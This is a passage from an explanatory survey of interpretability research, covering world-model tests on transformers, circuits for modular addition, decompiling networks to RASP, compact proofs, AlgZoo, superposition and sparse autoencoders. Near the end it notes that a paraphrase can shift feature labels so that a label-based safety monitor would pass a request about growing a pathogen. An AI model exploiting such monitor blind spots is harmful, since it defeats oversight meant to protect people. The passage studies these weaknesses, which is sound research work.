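Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for trips through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random routes. The last two columns of the table are scores from 0 to 1.

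| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By the older standards, all three models had learned the map. But when the researchers tried to draw a map from the random-route model's routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors couldn't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much better map.

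The shortest-route model also had trouble with detours. Its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers forced a random legal turn 1% of the time, and to below 10% when they did so 10% of the time. The random-route model still completed 97% of its trips when half of the turns were detours.

The first two models have low distinction scores partly because of their training. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and the test treats any turn with a probability below 1% as forbidden. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds as too sensitive, though it also warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound. The objection to the threshold applies less to the random-route model, which saw every kind of legal turn in training, so its failure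 on half of the compression tests is better evidence of an inconsistent map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers another way to test whether a model that predicts well has also learned the process that produced its data. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, while Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and used a program to find the formula that best described its force predictions.

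The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

The general version of this test is called an inductive bias probe. Researchers repeatedly train a network on small sets of new examples whose answers depend only on the state of the source, and check whether it generalises according to that state. Vafa and colleagues also tried this on networks trained on Othello. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When a network was trained further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with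 the correct legal moves. The researchers described the network as having recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

These results are compatible with the accurate linear probes. The activations can contain information that affects the predictions, but further training may still build a new answer from other features if those are easier to use. The inductive bias probe tests what a network reuses on a new task, which matters in practice, but a network that fails it may still represent the board.

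*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the failure with orbits. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. After training, its token representations still gave only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to make the model less sensitive to its own errors.

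The number of past positions the new models could use affected what they represented. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. The long-context models, which learned something closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's, also predicted future positions better.

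Over a short time step, a planet's next position is roughly a fixed combination of its last two positions plus a multiple of the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network that predicts accurately from only those two positions has to calculate something very close to the force, which makes the force result with two positions less surprising. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse instead.

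### Why the results differ

The positive and negative results partly come from different tests. The Manhattan models passed the kind of test used on Othello-GPT, since probes could read their current location, but failed when researchers compared different routes to the same place. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a network will treat every route to a state in the same way.

The training data also matters. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to both of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests and handled forced detours almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as there was a detour. Random games cover far more of what the rules allow, since experts avoid most legal moves. The championship collection was also more than a hundred times smaller.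 Karvonen's results suggest that training on a large enough collection of human games can produce an accurate internal representation of the board, though this evidence comes from probes and edits rather than the compression test.

Whether a network learns a property also depends on whether prediction requires it. Legal moves depend directly on the board, so representing the board lowers a network's loss. A network can predict a planet's next position without representing the force, if it has seen enough of the orbit. We therefore expect a network to learn the parts of a source that improve its predictions on common inputs, using whatever description is easiest to calculate.

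### From games to human text

The Othello and chess experiments refute the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics. Networks trained only on lists of moves formed representations of the board and used them to choose moves. These networks are also counterexamples to Bender and colleagues' claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the world, if that claim is meant to cover every network trained this way. The experiments don't affect their argument about communication, because an Othello game isn't a message from anyone.

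Human text is also much harder to learn from than game records. The rules of Othello never change, every game in the training data follows them, and the moves completely determine the board. Writers, however, leave things out, make mistakes and disagree. A large model might represent some widely discussed subjects consistently and others only as scattered rules, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

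Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often allowed different continuations after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is little evidence about current ones. Still, the result is a clear example of a model trained on human text getting the answers right without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

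*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closest to testing belief states in realistic text. Jerpelea used an existing language model, Gemma-2-2B, to write 400,000 short documents, and slightly altered its activations in one of eight ways as it wrote. The eight alterations formed a ring. At each token, there was a 95% chance of keeping the current alteration and a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. The text looked fairly ordinary, but Jerpelea knew its hidden source exactly.

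Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on this text and used a linear probe to look for the probabilities of the eight alterations. The probe had an R² of 0.49, and its top guess was the true alteration 58% of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text had been made would be right 76% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

A model can achieve most of this success without having learned the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the source could jump between any two alterations, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Both models could recognise the style of text each alteration produced, so only the gap between their scores suggests that the first model had learned which alteration was likely to come next. The gap disappeared, as it should, when Jerpelea tested only the text before the first change in each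 document.

The first model's representations of the eight alterations also contained a ring in the right order. That order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, though the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the representations. This experiment extends the probe evidence to realistic text. Jerpelea didn't edit the probabilities to see whether the predictions changed, so the experiment doesn't yet extend the intervention evidence.

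## Small networks translated back into programs

The Othello and chess experiments identified what some networks represent, but they didn't produce a program that could replace a network. Researchers have come closest to that with networks trained on one simple task, such as adding, sorting or finding the largest number in a list. A programmer can solve such a task in a few lines of code, and researchers can often test the network on every possible input.

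### Addition around a circle

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

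Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network first places each number on a circle. It represents a by cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs according to the trigonometric identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

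sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

If x is the angle for a and y the angle for b, the results give the position of a + b on the circle. The last matrices then give every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

When c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the score is 1. Every other answer scores less.

Suppose p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for two frequencies.

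| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the right answer here, but a second makes the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one much larger. The larger gap matters more with 113 numbers, because on a single circle the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies, which helps because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

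The network has about 226,000 weights, but this method fits in a few lines of code. To check that the two match, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and its loss was lower than the network's own. They also checked the intermediate steps and found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the combinations left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise.

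The formula also helped explain grokking. The researchers tracked the method as it formed by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Because the explanation revealed progress that the test scores missed, it is worth more than one that only reproduces the network's answers. But finding it took a lot of manual work, and the measurements apply only to this task.

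### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock algorithm and looked for it in similar networks they trained to add modulo 59. They found evidence of it in an ordinary one-layer transformer. When they fixed the attention equally across all tokens, the network still learned to add perfectly, but apparently by a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

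The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 (modulo 12), and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

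The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the score includes this weakness as an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The network uses several circles to handle pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle, since they are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

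Zhong and colleagues found that networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock algorithm, that wider networks tended to use the pizza algorithm, and that some networks seemed to mix the two. Many others used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by a strict criterion, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the researchers left for later study.

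Two later papers argue that the differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that two remainders can be enough to identify a number. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that the groups from different circles share. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held across transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general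 algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the trained networks from the pizza study and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons. In the supposed clock network, these inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the circle that the clock algorithm requires. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. If the paper is right, networks with ordinary attention combine the two numbers mainly in the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores could still be correct, but nearly three years after they published it, researchers still disagreed about the intermediate steps in a one-layer network.

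A network can also look unreadable because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Modular multiplication seemed to require every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple once the numbers are arranged as powers of one number. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Since the powers repeat every four steps, 2⁵ equals 2¹, so the answer is 2. The network turned multiplication into addition this way, then used circles as before.

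### RASP and Tracr

A formula suits addition, but many tasks involve moving information around a text, and for these it helps to have a programming language whose operations resemble a transformer's. Weiss and colleagues designed one called RASP in 2021. Its programs use three main kinds of operation:

- **Select** chooses which positions in the text each position looks at, such as "the one just before me" or "all those with the same token as mine".
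- **Aggregate** averages information from the selected positions. Together with select, it does the work of an attention head.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

A program that copies a list in which no item repeats needs two rounds of select and aggregate. In the first round, every position fetches the token before it. In the second, the current position finds the list position whose fetched token matches the token just written, and copies the token there. If the list is K, Q, M and the program has just written K, it finds the position after K and writes Q.

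Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles programs written in RASP into the weights of transformers that run them. Researchers can use these transformers to test methods of reading networks, because they already know how each one works. Several groups have tried to recover the original programs from the weights. But success on a compiled network may not carry over to a trained one, because the compiler arranges the weights to mirror the program and nothing in gradient descent requires that arrangement.

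### From trained transformers to RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on small transformers trained in the normal way. The method first translates the entire network into a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. However, it produces a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so one transformer with four layers of four heads each became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

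The method then removes every part that has little effect on the network's predictions and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". The four-layer network was trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, and its program shrank to three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the string and choose the letter with the largest share. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

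The researchers trained networks on tasks that included algorithms, such as copying and sorting, and formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a precise rule. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the researchers checked whether the networks still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched all the network's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

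| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The program for copying a list without repeats was the two-round method described above, which theorists had already proposed. The sorting program found the next item by giving the most attention to numbers slightly larger than the current one.

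One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep. The network has to say which symbols could come next. Attention can only average, so the network gets the share of opening and closing brackets and not their number. But the text also has a marker at the start, which occurs exactly once, and its share lets the network convert the other shares into counts. In ordinary code, the method is roughly this:

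```
open = (share of "(" − share of ")") / share of start marker
allow "("  if open < 4
allow ")"  if open > 0
allow end  if open = 0
```

These rules are less plain in the extracted program. It contains a function that the library couldn't replace, which the researchers interpreted by looking at its output for sample inputs. So even a short program can contain a function or a large matrix that somebody has to interpret. The researchers used more complicated versions of the method for networks trained on brackets nested two and twelve deep. Decompilation failed for networks trained on brackets nested three deep because the researchers couldn't make layer normalisation linear.

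Huang and colleagues argue that networks that fail on longer inputs probably have no short program to find, so they treat the failed decompilations as a finding about those networks. The table supports this, but not completely. On five formal languages, the network worked on longer inputs but decompilation still failed, so either the method missed a short program or the network works without one. The 90% threshold also allows a program to be wrong on up to one input in ten, so the program may not fully replace the network. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program, though they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

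In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) had earlier produced Python code from recurrent neural networks, which read one input at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers. Their system, MIPS, tries to describe that list with a few whole numbers. If it succeeds, it has turned the network into a machine with a limited number of states, and it can search for a formula for moving between them. For example, a network that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd needs only two states, and the formula is to switch states at every 1.

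MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4 solved 30 of the same 62 by writing code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, and both failed 19. A current language model would presumably do much better than GPT-4, but Michaud and colleagues mainly cared that MIPS gets its programs from the trained network and doesn't rely on code written by people.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Testing a program on sample inputs can't rule out errors on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using an explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this requires a lot of computation and no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees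 a high accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They worked by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In a hard case such as 8, 8, 8, 9, the 9 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three 8s share the rest.

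The researchers used this explanation to write proofs that relied on it to different degrees. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies, with the length of each proof measured by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treats attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
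| Also uses the preference for larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the network gets all the relevant ones right, it provably also gets inputs with more different numbers right. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the network's bias toward larger numbers saves far fewer operations and lowers the guaranteed accuracy far more. Some further simplifications reduced it to about 30%.

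Part of the reason is that the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. For example, the preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying several matrices, and a single simple pattern describes the result almost perfectly. But a proof that simplifies each matrix before multiplying them must allow for all the small errors adding up in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out in practice, which would be a serious problem for proofs about networks with many layers.

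The test seems to measure the quality of an explanation. Among proofs of the same type and length, those for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely tended to guarantee a higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it works however an explanation was found and rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A table of all the answers would be accurate but give a very long proof, and a simple but false description would guarantee very little accuracy. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no important new insights about these networks, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

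### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, regards an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, worked out from the weights rather than by testing it on examples. ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely.

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

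| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC divided the 10-weight network's possible inputs into regions where the output follows a linear formula, and checked each region. From this it calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by testing would take tens of thousands of examples.

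To decide whether this is a full understanding, ARC counts the bits of coincidence the explanation relies on. For example, the sign of a weight adds one bit, because the weight could have been either positive or negative. The explanation of the 10-weight network relies on about 40 bits. More than half of these come from two pairs of numbers that have to be equal to within one part in 2,048. Training had to select the weights carefully to make these numbers match so closely, and ARC thinks it plausible that training did about 40 bits of selection in total. If an explanation relies on no more bits than training selected, it leaves nothing surprising about the network's success. Checking every region of a much deeper network would fail this standard, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

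The 432-weight network has 16 neurons. One roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. After 3, 1 and 5, they would hold 3 and 2, which add up to the new maximum, 5. ARC found similar descriptions for three more neurons, but most of the other 11 have denser connections and are harder to separate. ARC also used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. The idea therefore works, but the trained network may not use it throughout. ARC could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random examples, and would consider a method that could a major breakthrough.

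The smaller Apertus model has about 18 million times as many weights as this network. ARC argues that fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding these networks first, because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. This is a good reason not to expect a complete account of a large model soon, but the number of weights isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. The modular-addition network is about 500 times larger than the one ARC couldn't fully explain, yet a formula with five terms reproduces its answers, although nobody has shown that this formula meets ARC's stricter standard. The four-layer transformer that counts letters had the same three-line program as the one-layer version. A very small network may be harder to read than a larger one because it has to use each neuron for several purposes.

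ARC is looking for an automatic way to produce such estimates for any network. It calls this goal ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because a computer could calculate an accurate estimate from the weights without producing anything a person could read.

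## Whether single neurons and learned features can be read

When a network only adds or sorts numbers, researchers can check a description of it against almost everything it does. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so most work on large models starts with the least demanding standard of legibility, labeling the parts. Researchers have disagreed about which parts to label. Neurons are already in the model, and anyone with the weights can record what activates each one. But in the early 2020s many researchers came to think that neurons were the wrong unit, and they began training a second network to find better units. In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons.

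### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are easy to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the neurons of early text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation.

Other neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several things with no obvious connection. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 became active for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. We can't tell from this neuron's activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and every later neuron that takes it as an input receives the same ambiguous signal.

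### Three features on two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose a network needs to represent three features (chess, cooking and tax) but has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. We can plot the two activations as a point on a plane. The network gives each feature its own direction on that plane, 120° from the other two. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding coordinate of the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

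| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Chess reading | Cooking reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess and cooking | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the readings are exact. For a text about cooking, the cooking reading is (−0.50)² + 0.87², which is 1, while the chess and tax readings are both −0.50 and are set to zero. With two features present, the reading for each is half the correct value. With all three, the directions cancel out and no information remains. Neither neuron has a simple label, because the first is positive for chess and negative for cooking and tax, and the second is positive for cooking and negative for tax.

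This arrangement is more useful when the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. A network that used one neuron for chess and the other for cooking would avoid these errors, but it would miss tax, which appears in 1 text in 100. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, two or more would appear together half the time, and superposition would be much less useful.

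*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one of the original experiments, in which a network with 30 neurons had to represent 400 features. When the features were common, the network represented 30 of them, with one neuron each, and left out the rest. As the features became rarer, the network began to represent four features with three neurons, or three with two.

Features also interfere less when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in Gemma-3-4B's residual stream typically overlap by about 1/√2,560, or 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the three directions on the plane. The stream could therefore hold far more than 2,560 features in superposition, as long as only a few are active at once. This doesn't show that large models actually use superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

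Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't settle the question either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and represents chess as (1, 1) and cooking as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis.

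### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network does use superposition, we would like to recover the original features from the activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this in two steps. It first converts the list of activations h into a longer list z, which holds one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts all the W's and b's to minimise the average of

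‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

In our example, h has two numbers and z has three. Each text about a single subject falls on one of three lines that start from the centre of the plane. The autoencoder has no information about chess, cooking or tax, but its loss for rebuilding these points is lowest when it learns the three directions and uses one feature at a time. Given the point (−0.50, 0.87), it would activate only the second feature.

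The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. If the true value of a feature is 1, the autoencoder's estimate z minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Many newer designs avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give values of k from 32 to 150 as typical.

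A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input:

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec.

A sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's output can show that "basketball" is present there. A transcoder can also show which properties of the input led the layer to add it, so researchers can trace circuits by connecting transcoder features from layer to layer.

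To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to summarise what those texts have in common. By 2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights, including GPT-4. Anyone can now look up features and their labels for several open Gemma and Llama models. Early studies on small models found that features had a single clear meaning more often than neurons did, and the multilingual Golden Gate Bridge feature showed that the method could also work on a large model.

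### Problems with learned dictionaries

A dictionary of features can have good labels and still leave out much of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Dictionaries have improved since then, but replacing activations at many layers adds further errors.

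The features also depend on choices the researchers make. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature for "bank" in a small dictionary might split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. That split is helpful, but others only separate individual words. In feature absorption, a specific feature is active in some cases where a general one should be. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. The label "starts with S" would then be wrong, and researchers could not discover the error by reading the texts on which the feature is most active. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50% of the features are almost never active.

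To test how stable the features are, researchers train the same kind of autoencoder on the same activations several times, changing only its random starting values. Often fewer than half of the features appear in every dictionary. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. So a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge probably isn't an accident of one training run, but the lack of a feature for some rare concept is little evidence that the model doesn't represent it. There may also be no single correct dictionary, because several sets of directions can rebuild the activations about equally well.

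Features with readable labels can appear even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automatic scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network still computes different numbers for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", which is very easy to label. But there is no reason to expect a random network to represent a French description of a bridge like an English one, so the result weakens the evidence from interpretability scores much more than the evidence from features that respond to the same meaning in different languages.

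In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests using sparse autoencoder features, and compared the results with ordinary linear probes on the original activations. The probes generalised better to new kinds of request, and the team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Probes have an advantage because researchers train them on labelled examples of exactly what they want to find. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering what a model represents, and probes or similar methods for looking for something specific.

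### When a synonym changes the features

If features stand for meanings, we would expect a sentence and its paraphrase to activate mostly the same ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models. They found the 20 most active features for each sentence, changed the wording, and compared the top 20 before and after using the Jaccard index. This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 if all 20 features are the same, and 10/30, or 0.33, if ten are.

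The table shows averages over all layers for three of the models. In the first test, Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet. In the second, a language model rephrased the sentence.

| Model | Method | One synonym | Rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
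| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise that the overlap can fall by 73% after one synonym and by 95% after rephrasing, but both figures come from the worst layer for the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The averages in the table imply that about 11 to 18 of the top 20 features remain after a single synonym, and about 5 to 14 remain after rephrasing. That is still a serious problem for anyone who uses the features to monitor a model. In one of their examples, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen change from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on the labels would let the request through.

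The features might change because the second network is unreliable, or because the language model treats the two sentences differently. A dictionary synonym doesn't always fit the context, and the language model changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that we should expect stable features only from a stable model.

They also measured the reliability of the second network separately, by calculating an upper limit on how far its output could be from the real activations for any input in a region around a sentence. For GPT-2, this limit was substantial in every layer and grew in later layers. Further training of one GPT-2 autoencoder reduced it by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. Since the retrained autoencoder matches the model much more closely, they think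 most of the remaining instability comes from GPT-2. This explanation is plausible for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The paper doesn't show how much of the problem would remain in a large current model that handles paraphrases well.

### The case for going back to neurons

All these problems concern the second network, and we could avoid them if a model's own neurons were readable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they are readable. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that he and others had misdiagnosed superposition, partly from examples he had helped to find.

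In one of these examples, a circuit in InceptionV1, information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. He also now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

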